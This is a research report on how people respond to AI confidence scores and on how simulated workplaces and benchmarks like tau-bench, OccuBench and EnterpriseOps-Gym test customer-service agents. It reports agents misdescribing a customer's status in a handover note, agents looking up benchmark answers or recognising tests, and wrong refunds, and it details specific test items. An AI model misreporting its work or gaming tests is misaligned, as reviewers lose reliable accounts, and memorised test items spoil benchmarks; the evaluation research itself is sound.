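| Display | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
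|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 67.4% | 65.7% |
| One score for the answer | 65.7% | 61.7% |
| A score for each reasoning step | 66.9% | 64.6% |
| Highlighted words | 73.0% | 64.8% |

None of the differences in accuracy is statistically significant. Highlighting words raised agreement with both right and wrong answers by about 6 percentage points, so it seems to have made people more trusting without making them more selective.

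Showing people scores for each reasoning step reduced the share of questions on which they searched the web from 34.2% to 24.7%. With these scores, people searched on 33.9% of the questions the AI got wrong and 15.7% of those it got right, while the group without scores showed no significant difference between the two. Villavicencio and colleagues interpret the overall drop as a sign that the scores steered people away from independent checking. But the scores may have saved people unnecessary searches while leaving most of the useful ones, even though accuracy did not improve.

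Even perfectly calibrated confidence can be hard to combine with what a person already knows. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez tested this in a card game with 703 people in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025). In each round, players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile. They then saw the AI's calibrated confidence and could change their guess.

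In one group, the researchers chose which cards players saw so that, among piles with the same AI confidence, those with more red cards tended to look less red. Players whose first guess was poor switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points less often in this group than in groups that saw more representative cards. Adjusting the AI's confidence to fit the players' own confidence recovered only about 2 points. An airline could have this problem if, among refund requests with the same AI confidence, polished doctor's letters reassured employees but were forged more often than plain ones.

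### How people respond to miscalibrated numbers

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, measured the harm from inaccurate AI confidence. They asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The AI showed a different level of confidence to each of three groups of 42.

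| AI's average confidence | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy from the advice |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40.5% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (accurate) | 57.0% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 69.6% | 7.2 points |

When the AI's stated confidence was 10 percentage points too high or too low, people's accuracy was about 5 points lower. Only 29% of people using the underconfident AI and 26% using the overconfident one noticed the problem. In a second experiment, the researchers told people about the miscalibration and gave them feedback on practice tasks. About three-quarters then recognized it, but they also lost trust in the AI's answers, and their joint accuracy did not improve. Correcting a confidence figure before displaying it therefore seems better than displaying it with a warning.

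*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 study by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which exaggerated AI confidence improved people's decisions. This could happen when people would otherwise ignore an AI that performs better than they do. The same exaggeration would do harm when the person is right.

Nizri and colleagues tested whether people's decisions follow calibrated numbers more closely than uncalibrated ones. In one experiment, 150 people in five groups saw rain forecasts and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. Calibrating the forecasts lowered their expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.089 to 0.008, but this alone did not make decisions follow the forecasts more closely. A second experiment, on loan approvals, gave similar results.

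People may also perceive an accurate probability inaccurately. The researchers used a formula from prospect theory, a theory of how people weigh risks:

perceived probability = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ = 0.71, an estimate for people in the United States, a displayed 90% feels like 79%, and a displayed 10% feels like 17%. The researchers therefore made the displayed numbers more extreme, which brought people's decisions closer to the forecasts in both experiments. This doesn't show that people made better decisions. An airline that used this adjustment would also have to keep the original number for its software, since the adjusted one is no longer calibrated.

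### Learning from outcomes

People can learn to correct for biased AI confidence if they quickly find out whether the AI was right. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge 50 AI answers as right or wrong. People had only the AI's confidence to judge from, and they received feedback after every judgment. The AI was right half the time.

| AI's confidence | People's accuracy, first 10 answers | People's accuracy, last 10 answers |
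|---|---|---|
| Centred on 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed, so that higher meant worse | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers modelled people's judgments with the formula used in Platt scaling and let feedback gradually change its two constants. At the start, people treated a stated confidence of 50% as about 65%. They learned to correct confidence levels that were too high or too low, but 44% of those who saw reversed confidence failed to learn the pattern.

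A refund reviewer would probably learn much less than the participants in this experiment did. The AI's confidence in the experiment separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.99, while the agent signals described earlier mostly scored between 0.5 and 0.85. The participants also got immediate feedback, but an airline may not discover a wrong refund until an audit.

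A lack of feedback might explain some of the disappointing results in earlier research. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' study and found that only 10 included feedback on outcomes. The combination of person and AI beat the better of the two alone by 0.12 standard deviations with feedback, and fell short by 0.17 without it. The evidence is tentative, because neither figure is clearly different from zero and none of the studies randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not.

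Displayed confidence can also change how sure people are of themselves. In *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 270 people predicted incomes in 40 cases alone, then 40 with an AI, then 40 alone again. Their confidence in their own decisions moved towards the AI's and stayed closer to it after the AI was gone. Feedback reduced the effect. An airline that wants an independent second opinion should therefore ask for the employee's judgment before showing her the AI's confidence, though confidence levels she saw in earlier cases could still influence her.

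### Amazon's guidance for reviewers

AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, recommends showing people who review an agent's decisions how confident the agent is, along with a plain-language explanation, similar past decisions and warnings of possible manipulation (*AGENTSEC07-BP02 Clear confidence indicators and manipulation warnings*). It also advises operators to flag a decision if its confidence differs significantly from the historical average for that type of operation.

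AWS guidance distinguishes two kinds of review. In the evaluator pattern, the reviewer decides whether the agent's recommendation is correct, and the agent's confidence is useful. In the gate pattern, the reviewer decides whether to allow a risky action. The guidance considers the agent's confidence less useful there, because the agent wouldn't have proposed an action it had assessed as wrong. AWS recommends independent policy checks and tests for unusual behaviour instead.

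That reason is overstated, since an agent can propose the best option it has found and still be unsure of it. But the recommendation is sensible, because an agent may be very confident even when a dishonest customer has misled it. A refund review combines both patterns, so the employee needs the agent's confidence and a separate check of the policy.

One of AWS's suggested scores measures whether the source material supports the agent's response, not the probability that the action will succeed. A reply that accurately summarizes an outdated policy could score well and still lead to a wrong refund, so the report to operators has to specify what the score measures.

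AWS cites only its own documentation and product announcements, not studies of reviewers. The experiments above partly support its advice on confidence, but none of them tested showing reviewers similar past decisions alongside the confidence score. Berger and colleagues' results suggest that past decisions could help if reviewers also see how those decisions turned out. However, AWS advises operators to store decisions and their confidence scores and doesn't mention outcomes. Without outcomes, an employee would see that the airline had approved 50 similar refunds, but not that 20 of them were mistakes.

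### When a percentage is only decoration

One objection to displaying a confidence percentage is that it is uninformative unless someone has checked it against outcomes. Kaddour and colleagues' study of software repairs supports this objection, since GPT-5.2-Codex predicted an average success rate of 73% but achieved 35%. A reviewer who saw "73%" and believed it would have been better off with no number. Li and colleagues' city experiment suggests that she might well have believed it, since most participants did not notice much smaller errors.

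A measured confidence number can still help. In the same experiment, people gained the most from the AI's advice when its average confidence matched its accuracy. In another experiment, described in a UC Irvine talk abstract (2025), people made better decisions when the AI's confidence more clearly separated its right answers from its wrong ones. According to the abstract, a less accurate AI can lead to better human decisions if its confidence is more informative. The airline should therefore measure discrimination as well as calibration.

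These experiments compare better confidence numbers with worse ones, so they don't show that a good number is better than none. The case for measured confidence is stronger when software uses it to choose which refunds an employee reviews, because that doesn't depend on how the employee interprets a percentage. For a new kind of refund with no audited cases, the airline could leave the confidence field empty and write "not yet measured" beside the past success rate.

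## How a simulated workplace for testing agents is built

An airline with no audited cases of a new kind of refund can get outcomes by running its agent in a simulated workplace. The simulation has five parts: a database in a known starting state, tools that read and change it, a written policy, a simulated user with a goal the agent can't see, and a checker that decides whether the run succeeded. Because the builders control all five, they can restore the database after each run and repeat the case with another agent or a different customer.

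### One refund case from start to score

In one task from *τ²-bench*, which kept the airline database of the original *τ-bench*, a model plays a customer called Raj Sanchez. EvalScope, a software package for testing language models, publishes the task's full record. The model gets Sanchez's name, his customer number and a request to cancel his trip from Philadelphia to LaGuardia. It also gets instructions that the agent never sees. If the agent refuses to cancel the trip, Sanchez should say that a support representative has already approved the cancellation. He doesn't want to cancel without a refund.

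The facts that decide the case are in the database. Sanchez has an uninsured economy ticket that he booked between 24 and 48 hours ago, the airline hasn't cancelled the flight, and he has changed his plans. Under the policy, the agent has to refuse. The record lists two expected actions, looking up the customer and looking up the reservation. Neither changes the database, so its correct final state is the same as its starting state.

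*Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports two runs of this task with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In one, the agent mistakenly treated the booking as less than 24 hours old. Sanchez agreed to cancel on the understanding that he would get a full refund, and the agent cancelled the trip. In the other, extra software checked each proposed change against the policy and the customer's instructions, and the agent refused and offered to pass the case to a person.

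The score of a run is

score = database check × communication check

and each check is 0 or 1. The database check compares the final records with the correct ones. The communication check looks for facts the agent had to tell the customer, and it is automatically 1 if there are none, as in 44 of the 50 airline tasks. Only the database matters in Sanchez's case, so the first run scored 0 and the second scored 1.

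An agent that refused every request would also score 1 here. In EvalScope's record of another cancellation task, the list of expected actions is empty, so the agent can pass without looking up the reservation. Both records include a written condition requiring the agent to refuse. A language model could check the conversation against this condition, but Wang and colleagues left such conditions out of the score.

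*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) examines what the database check misses. A language model flagged 32 of GPT-5's successful airline runs for breaking procedure, and a closer review confirmed 30 of them. In one, a customer claimed to be a Gold member. The agent looked her up and found she was a regular member, but still called her a Gold member in its note to the employee taking over. An employee who trusted the note could have paid her compensation she wasn't owed.

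The check can also be too strict. Another simulated customer asked to cancel a ticket that didn't qualify, and the agent refused but offered her a new booking, which the policy allows. She accepted but ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never made the booking and scored 1. Making the booking would have scored 0, because the task's author hadn't anticipated that outcome. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* page reports known faults in the grading or wording of 24 tasks in the original airline test.

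### When the customer can act too

Sanchez can only talk, but a customer with a broken phone connection has to do part of the repair. *τ²-bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added telecom tasks that require this. The agent has 13 tools for the phone company's records, and the simulated user has 30 for a simulated phone. The agent can't switch off airplane mode, so it has to talk the customer through it. When the agent asks what the status bar shows, the simulated user calls a tool and reports the result, which makes it less likely to invent an answer.

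A program builds the tasks from small problems. Each problem has functions that create it (switch on airplane mode), functions that solve it (switch it off) and functions that test the result (check that the phone is connected). The program takes at most one problem from each of 15 groups and joins them into a task. It then confirms that the full solution passes every test and that the task stays unsolved until the last step. The program produced 2,285 tasks, and the benchmark uses 114 of them.

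OpenAI's GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the telecom tasks, 56% of the airline tasks and 74% of the retail tasks. When GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, both now old models, controlled the phone themselves, they solved 18 and 25 percentage points more of the telecom tasks, respectively. Barres and colleagues attribute the difference to the difficulty of guiding a user. However, the agents working alone also received a summary of the problem and the criteria for success, which could explain part of the difference.

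Running all 279 tasks once with GPT-4.1 cost about $40, about 40% of which went to the simulated users. The cost depends heavily on how much text the models reread at each step. Inspect Evals' *Tau2* page warns that the airline tasks alone might use 60 million tokens with GPT-5 nano, a small model, with about 82% of them being repeated text that the provider has stored. Inspect Evals also offers a newer banking test, in which the agent has to find rules in a knowledge base of about 215,000 tokens.

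### Real software, simulated tools and digital twins

The tools in *τ-bench* are small programs written for the test. Builders who want a more realistic workplace can run real business software in a sandbox, an isolated copy that can't affect live systems. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) did this with ServiceNow (IT support), GitLab (software development) and ERPNext (business records such as orders and stock), and its checker looked up the results in the software itself. TheAgentCompany, as described in *TheMCPCompany* (2025), simulates a small software firm with real chat and project tools and simulated colleagues, and gives partial credit at checkpoints.

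Real software reproduces side effects that the test's builders might not know about. For example, closing one record can trigger a script that updates several others. *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?* (2026) contains 27,243 such changes, recorded on a live business platform in 64 fictional organizations. But the data in the software can still be unrealistically tidy. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) describes a simulated company with conflicting timestamps, incomplete records and lists that are cut off without warning. Agents that did well on simpler tests made mistakes there, such as issuing wrong refunds.

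A language model can also simulate the tools. Given a description of the workplace, it writes the reply a real system might return. This lets builders test agents on jobs whose software they can't obtain, but the model may forget or invent facts.

A digital twin is a model of a particular physical operation, kept up to date with data from it. An airport's twin might take in the positions of aircraft, gates and crews, and calculate which connections passengers would miss if an agent held a flight. Past data can't show what would have happened after a decision nobody has made, so for unusual actions the result depends on the model's assumptions. The airline would still need a simulated user to play the passengers.

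Some companies use the term "digital twin" more loosely. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) uses a product that generates a "digital twin of a company", with invented employees, customers, contracts and support tickets. Since the company is also invented, the product's output is closer to software in a sandbox than to a model of a real operation.

| Environment | Main cost | What it can represent | Main weakness |
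|---|---|---|---|
| Real software in a sandbox | Installing each program, filling it with data and resetting it after every run | Exact rules, error messages and side effects | Covers only software the builder can obtain |
| Language model playing the tools | A model call for every tool reply, and checks of the simulator | Almost any job that can be described in text | Can lose track of facts or invent rules |
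| Digital twin | Live data feeds, engineering and regular comparison with the operation | Queues, delays and limited capacity at one site | Uncertain for actions nobody has tried |

### OccuBench

The largest of these tests by range of jobs is OccuBench. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OCCUBENCH*, had a language model simulate 100 workplaces in ten industries, including train dispatch, production scheduling and emergency triage. The simulator gets a configuration c, which consists of the rules of the workplace, a list of tools, the starting state and notes on what each value means. At every step it computes

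(new state, reply) = f(current state, tool call; c)

The simulation's state exists only in the text the model has read and written so far, not in a database. Only the model's consistency prevents contradictions, such as a train being in two places at once.

A group of language models also wrote the tasks, solution plans and marking criteria. They ran each task several times and dropped those that agents always or never solved. The remaining 382 tasks take 16.2 tool calls on average. Another model marks each agent's whole run instead of only its final state. In one task, a delivery van has 28% of its battery left, and its charge must stay above 15%. Claude Opus 4.6 recharged first and passed. DeepSeek V3.2 delivered the right package but failed because it arrived with 12.5%.

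Hu and colleagues tested 15 models, which completed between 53.4% and 79.6% of the tasks with Gemini 3 Flash as the simulator. Transport was the hardest industry, with an average of 56.2%, and business the easiest, with 70.1%. They conclude that each model has its own profile of strengths, but the evidence for this is weak in the smaller industries. Every science score is a multiple of one sixteenth, which suggests there were only 16 science tasks, so a single task would move a model's score by about 6 points.

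They also ran eight of the agents with two other simulators. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| Agent | Gemini 3 Flash as simulator | Qwen 3.5 Plus as simulator | GPT-5.2 as simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 79.6 | 74.3 | 42.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.3 | 68.6 | 28.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 66.2 | 33.5 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 69.9 | 61.8 | 28.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 69.6 | 65.2 | 29.6 |
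| Kimi K2.5 | 64.1 | 52.4 | 23.0 |
| GLM-5 | 62.6 | 64.1 | 23.6 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 53.9 | 54.7 | 25.4 |

GPT-5.2 was the best agent but the worst simulator. As the simulator in one task, it added two empty rooms to a hospital, and the agent put a patient in one. In another, it rejected a refund because the return period had expired, although the task contained no such rule. Any new simulator would probably have lowered agents' success rate somewhat, because Hu and colleagues had kept only tasks that agents could solve with Gemini 3 Flash as the simulator.

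The Gemini and Qwen simulators put 24 of the 28 pairs of agents in the same order, and Hu and colleagues consider such rankings reliable. They say that the four disagreements involve small gaps, but Kimi K2.5 beat MiniMax M2.7 by 10 points with one simulator and lost by 2 with the other. An operator choosing between two agents should therefore try more than one simulator. For work that needs exact figures, such as payments, Hu and colleagues recommend real systems.

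### EnterpriseOps-Gym

*EnterpriseOps-Gym*, which ServiceNow's research group released in March 2026, keeps its state in real databases. It has 164 tables and 512 tools, and experts prepared its 1,150 tasks in eight areas such as customer service, human resources and IT. A task can take up to 34 steps. According to the project page, database queries check the final state, and a task counts as a success only if every check passes.

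Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the 14 models in the original study, succeeded on 37.4% of tasks. Giving models a plan written by a person raised their success rates by 14 to 35 percentage points, so planning, rather than calling the tools, accounts for much of the difficulty.

Artificial Analysis announced an independent leaderboard for the test in July (*EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA*, 2026). Claude Fable 5 has the highest of the newest scores at 51.1%, followed by Gemini 3.7 Flash at 50.4% and Gemini 3.5 Flash at 50.1%, but the gaps are too small to rank the three models. Artificial Analysis has also tested GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and neither reached the top three. In the mode used for these scores, agents start with the right tools for the task. They would probably do worse if they had to find those tools among all 512.

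### Measuring consistency with pass^k

These success rates are averages. The metric pass^k is the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at the same task. The table gives pass^8 for three agents that each succeed 90% of the time.

| Pattern of success | Calculation | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds 90% of the time | 0.9⁸ | 43% |
| Half the tasks always succeed, half succeed 80% of the time | (1 + 0.8⁸) / 2 | 58% |
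| 90% of tasks always succeed, 10% never do | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 | 90% |

For a given average success rate, pass^k is lowest when all tasks are equally reliable, so an agent that averages 90% has a pass^8 of at least 43%. A pass^8 above that minimum means that failures are concentrated in certain tasks.

The pass^8 figure of 58% applies when the same request comes up eight times, for example because a cancelled flight leaves many passengers with the same question. If the airline instead gets eight requests drawn at random from the tasks in the second row, each has a 90% chance of success, and the chance that all eight succeed is still 43%.

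To estimate pass^k, testers run each task n times and count the successes, c. *CAST* (2026), a study of training agents to use tools, uses the standard estimate, which is the average over tasks of

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no failure. With 9 successes in 10 attempts and k = 8, it is 9/45, or 20%. Raising the observed rate to the eighth power would give 43% for that task, which looks more sensible but is too high on average. For a task that really succeeds 90% of the time, ten attempts and that shortcut give an average estimate of 55%, whereas the standard formula averages the correct 43%.

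Pass@k, a similarly named metric, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. An agent that succeeds half the time has a pass@8 of 99.6% and a pass^8 of 0.4%. Pass@k may suit a programmer who can test eight patches and keep one that works, but an airline needs its agent to handle a customer's refund correctly on the first attempt.

### Choosing the scenarios

An airline could start by building test cases from past customer requests, which show what customers ask for and how often. But these records leave out customers who gave up before reaching anyone, and requests that a new policy or product will create. Past decisions can also be wrong, so someone has to check each one before the test treats it as the correct answer. Customers may also phrase requests differently when they know they are talking to an AI, and the old records won't include those changes.

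Generated customers add variety. *τ²-bench* gives some telecom customers a persona, such as a patient office administrator or a retired librarian who gets flustered by technical terms. Agents tended to do better with the administrator than with the librarian. Surprisingly, they did no better with customers who had no persona than with the librarian. *τ-trait*, an extension of *τ-bench* that *CAST* also uses, has 218 tasks with varied customer behaviour in retail, air travel, telecom and telehealth. Personas cover only the traits the builders thought of, and change how a customer talks more than what the customer needs.

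Builders can also make harder versions of a known case. *GRADUS* (2026) starts with an uninsured economy ticket that the agent must refuse to cancel. In the next version, the customer asks for a workaround, and the agent must find that upgrading the ticket to business class makes it cancellable. A third version adds a baggage request for another reservation. Upgrading Raj Sanchez's ticket would probably make it cancellable too, but an agent that upgraded and cancelled it would score 0, because his task allows no change to the database. In *PolicyBank* (2026), one variant has an insured customer cancel because he lost his job, which tests how the agent treats a reason the written policy doesn't list.

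A model that generates test scenarios can also specify the wrong expected behaviour for them. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a generated airline task in which a customer only wants to cancel his flight, but the expected behaviour begins with helping him change it and asking how he wants to pay. An agent that followed the policy could therefore fail the test.

Past failures make useful tests because they show whether a fix worked, but they reveal little about failures nobody has noticed yet. They also make the average score hard to interpret. Suppose an agent gets 98% of routine refunds and 70% of disputed ones right. If disputes make up a fifth of real requests, its success rate will be 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 70% = 92.4%. In a test that is half disputes, the same agent scores 84%. The airline can correct for this if it records results separately for each kind of request and knows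 how common each kind is. OccuBench's scores don't allow this correction, because Hu and colleagues removed the tasks that agents always solved and kept the hardest version of each of the others.

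## Testing agents with faults, altered tools and reworded requests

Once the airline has its test cases, it can run each one again with a single change. The booking system might time out, the reservation lookup might return dates in a new format, or the customer might write "hi pls cancel my trip, dr says no flying" instead of a full sentence. The correct decision is the same in every version, so if the agent now gets the refund wrong, the cause is either the change or random variation between runs.

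Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. The models worked on GAIA's 165 web and file tasks and on the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that remain after removing the 24 flawed ones. The researchers ran the tasks normally, with injected faults, with altered tool formats, and with five rewordings of each request.

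The final version also blocked three ways agents could find GAIA's answers or recognize the test, including a file that contained the answers and websites that had copied them, according to the project's dashboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. An agent that looks up the answer can seem very robust, since rewording the question doesn't change what it finds.

### The robustness ratio

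Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness as

robustness = min(accuracy when disturbed / normal accuracy, 1)

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash normally answered 46.7% of the GAIA questions correctly. Its ratio for reworded questions was 0.69, so it got about 0.69 × 46.7% = 32% of those right. Its ratio for faults was 0.97, so it got about 45% right with faults. The ratio is capped at 1, even if an agent does better when disturbed.

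The table gives the ratios for seven of the models, with the airline tasks first and GAIA second in each cell. It uses Princeton's *Provider* page for Google, the *GPT-5.5*, *GPT-5.2* and *Claude 3 Haiku* pages for the airline tasks, and the *Benchmark* page for GAIA.

| Model | Normal accuracy | Faults | Altered formats | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5%, 12.9% | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.94, 0.94 | 1.00, 0.66 |
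| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.0%, 46.7% | 0.78, 0.97 | 0.85, 0.96 | 0.83, 0.69 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3%, 33.2% | 1.00, 0.62 | 0.89, 1.00 | 0.87, 0.73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.8%, 52.5% | 1.00, 0.95 | 1.00, 0.97 | 0.79, 0.82 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5%, 62.8% | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.92, 0.96 | 1.00, 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.8%, 79.2% | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.92, 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.1%, 76.2% | 0.98, 0.99 | 1.00, 0.96 | 0.84, 0.86 |

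An agent can have a high ratio and still fail most tasks. Claude 3 Haiku completed only a fifth of the tasks, but its three airline ratios average 0.98, slightly above GPT-5.5's 0.97.

Faults and altered formats had little effect on most models. On GAIA, 14 of the 15 kept at least 95% of their accuracy under faults, while GPT-5.2 fell from 33% to about 21%. All 15 kept at least 91% of their accuracy with altered formats. Rewording the requests had a larger effect, and 11 of the 15 models lost more than a tenth of their GAIA accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that accuracy drops less on the airline tasks because only a few sequences of tool calls make sense there. On GAIA, a small misreading can lead the agent to run a different web search, and later steps then build on that search.

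### How hard the disturbances were

The fault test was much milder than its settings suggest. The researchers' software injected a fault into 20% of tool calls, but their published code retries a failed call up to three times, with successive recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%, before the agent receives an error. A fault survives all three retries with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105, so an agent would see an error in only 0.20 × 0.105 = 2.1% of its calls. In a run with ten calls, the chance of at least one error is 19%. An agent that failed every run containing an error would still score about 0.81. Scores near 1 therefore show that agents recovered from occasional errors, but they are weak evidence of how agents would cope if the airline's booking system failed for an hour.

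The faults were also easy to recognize. Timeouts, server errors, rate-limit errors and network failures made up 90% of them, and the rest were incomplete, malformed or empty replies. None of the faults was a believable wrong value.

The format changes were also mild. A typical change renamed "flight_number" to "flightNumber", turned 14:00 into 2:00 PM and wrapped the reply in an extra layer. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test larger changes, such as a new version of a tool or a reorganized database.

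OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the rewordings, adding typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. The paper describes only one check on their content, which removed rewordings shorter than ten characters, so some may have changed the task. One published example asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A rewording names Paris, which removes a step. Other rewordings may have lost a detail the agent needed, and a lower score on those wouldn't mean that the agent was fragile. Comparisons between models are safer because all of them received the same rewordings. GPT-5.5 kept 91% of its GAIA accuracy, while Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 69%.

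Rabanser and colleagues argue that tests like these could have exposed the weakness behind the Replit deletion by checking whether the agent still obeyed a reworded instruction to leave the database alone. That is plausible, but they didn't run such a test on Replit's agent.

### Different results from the same request

The study also repeated each task without any disturbance. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its attempts at a task, its outcome consistency is

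(2p − 1)²

A task's score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. A benchmark's score is the average of its tasks' scores. The 15 models' scores, averaged over both benchmarks, ranged from 0.55 to 0.87.

GPT-5.5 scored 0.83 on the airline tasks. The paper describes five runs of each task, but the dashboard's airline figures are consistent only with three. Assuming three runs, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 62 of 78 attempts and had mixed results on 5 of the 26 tasks. It succeeded in all three runs on 18 or 19 tasks, so its pass^3 was 69% or 73%, below its average success rate of 79.5%.

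The number of runs affects the score. An agent with an even chance of success on every task would average 0.33 with three runs and 0.20 with five, even though its true consistency is 0. The researchers set the models to always pick the most probable token where the provider allowed it. They warn that this could overstate the consistency of agents that run with more randomness.

Two further measures compare the actions an agent takes and the resources it uses across repeated runs. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of actions each time but in a different order. On GAIA, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.82 for choosing similar actions and 0.61 for taking them in a similar order. Order often doesn't matter. For example, the refund agent can look up the customer before or after the reservation, but it has to get her consent before it cancels anything.

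Inconsistency also makes robustness harder to measure. If an agent has an 80% chance of completing a task, two runs without a fault will have different outcomes 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. So if the agent succeeds without a fault and then fails with one, that is weak evidence that the fault caused the failure. The airline needs several runs with the fault and several without it.

### Why newer agents look better calibrated

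Each agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing a task. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on the airline tasks but stagnated or worsened on GAIA.

| Model | Airline tasks: ECE, AUROC | GAIA: ECE, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.67, 0.41 | 0.62, 0.73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.40, 0.53 | 0.37, 0.77 |
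| GPT-5.2 | 0.27, 0.57 | 0.19, 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.23, 0.67 | 0.29, 0.75 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.11, 0.72 | 0.12, 0.76 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.19, 0.52 | 0.21, 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.17, 0.57 | 0.21, 0.72 |

The newer models had lower ECE on the airline tasks because their accuracy rose, not because their confidence fell. If an agent is overconfident at every level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. By that estimate, average confidence was about 88% for Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.2, 90% for GPT-5.5 and almost 100% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. I expect much of the gap between confidence and accuracy to return on harder tasks. Claude's results on GAIA look more like an improvement in the confidence estimates themselves. Claude Opus 4.5 was well calibrated, and Opus 4.7 was the only model that was consistently underconfident.

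Discrimination on the airline tasks also rose unevenly. GPT-5.5 ranked its runs better than GPT-5.2 did, but the two newest Gemini models did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Rabanser and colleagues report that for most models, accepting only the most confident airline runs worked no better than accepting runs at random.

A wrong answer key can make any agent look overconfident. If the key expects a cancellation that the policy forbids, an agent that correctly refuses with 95% confidence is recorded as confident and wrong. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the verified airline tasks, the 24 excluded tasks have flaws of this kind, along with wrong passenger details, ambiguous wording and dates that have already passed.

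For earlier runs of GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting, Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)* page for all 50 tasks reports an accuracy of 51.6% and an ECE of 0.32, while the page for the 26 verified tasks reports 67.7% and 0.19. The agent's average confidence was about 84% on the full set and 87% on the verified set, so most of the difference in ECE came from accuracy. If both pages use the same runs, the agent was about 81% confident on the 24 flawed tasks and got credit for 34% of them. Some of those tasks may also be harder, so the answer key may not explain the whole gap.

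### Does reliability lag behind accuracy?

The study's headline is that reliability has improved much less than accuracy. Its overall score is

reliability = (consistency + predictability + robustness) / 3

Consistency averages the scores for outcomes, actions and resources. Predictability is 1 minus the Brier score, and robustness averages the three ratios.

Safety is a separate score because an average could hide rare but severe mistakes. It equals 1 minus the product of the share of runs that broke a rule and the average severity of those violations. On the airline tasks, a language model judged that GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 6.4% of runs, with an average severity of 0.60 out of 1, which gives a safety score of 1 − 0.064 × 0.60 = 0.96. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations across the models.

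The next table averages the dashboard's scores for the five most accurate and the five least accurate of the 15 models.

| Score | Five least accurate | Five most accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 33% | 77% |
| Consistency | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Predictability | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Robustness | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Overall reliability | 0.73 | 0.85 |

The 44-percentage-point rise in accuracy can't be compared directly with the 0.12 rise in reliability, although the difference seems to support the headline. Robustness makes up a third of the reliability score and was already 0.90 for the weakest models, so even perfect robustness would have added only 0.03 to their overall score. Their robustness was this high partly because the test used mild faults and format changes. A harder test would leave more room for improvement and might show whether newer models had gained a lot.

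The models' reliability is also closely correlated with their accuracy, at 0.92 across the 15 models. Much of this is built into the score, because an overconfident agent's Brier score improves whenever its accuracy does. An agent that stated 85% confidence every time would have a predictability of 0.51 at the weaker group's accuracy and 0.82 at the stronger group's. The actual figures are 0.57 and 0.81, so higher accuracy could explain the gain in predictability without any improvement in self-knowledge.

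Without that gain, the headline looks better supported. Consistency has the most room left to improve, and it rose by only about 0.05. However, the consistency score also falls when an agent reaches the right answer in different ways, which an airline might not mind.

Princeton reports that GPT-5.5 is no more reliable than its predecessors on GAIA, but that depends on which predecessor it is compared with. GPT-5.5 scores 0.79 there and GPT-5.2 without extra reasoning scores 0.72, so the claim may refer to the version of GPT-5.2 with extra reasoning.

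Rabanser and colleagues argue for measuring reliability separately from capability because current agents are far from perfectly accurate, and two agents with the same accuracy can fail in different ways. The dashboard supports them, with one agent at 50.3% accuracy scoring 0.80 for reliability and another at 52.8% scoring 0.73. They accept that a perfectly accurate model would be reliable anyway, since it would be consistent and could be calibrated by always claiming to be certain. I think their argument justifies measuring consistency and robustness, but not treating the overall score as independent of capability.

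### Faults that look like normal replies

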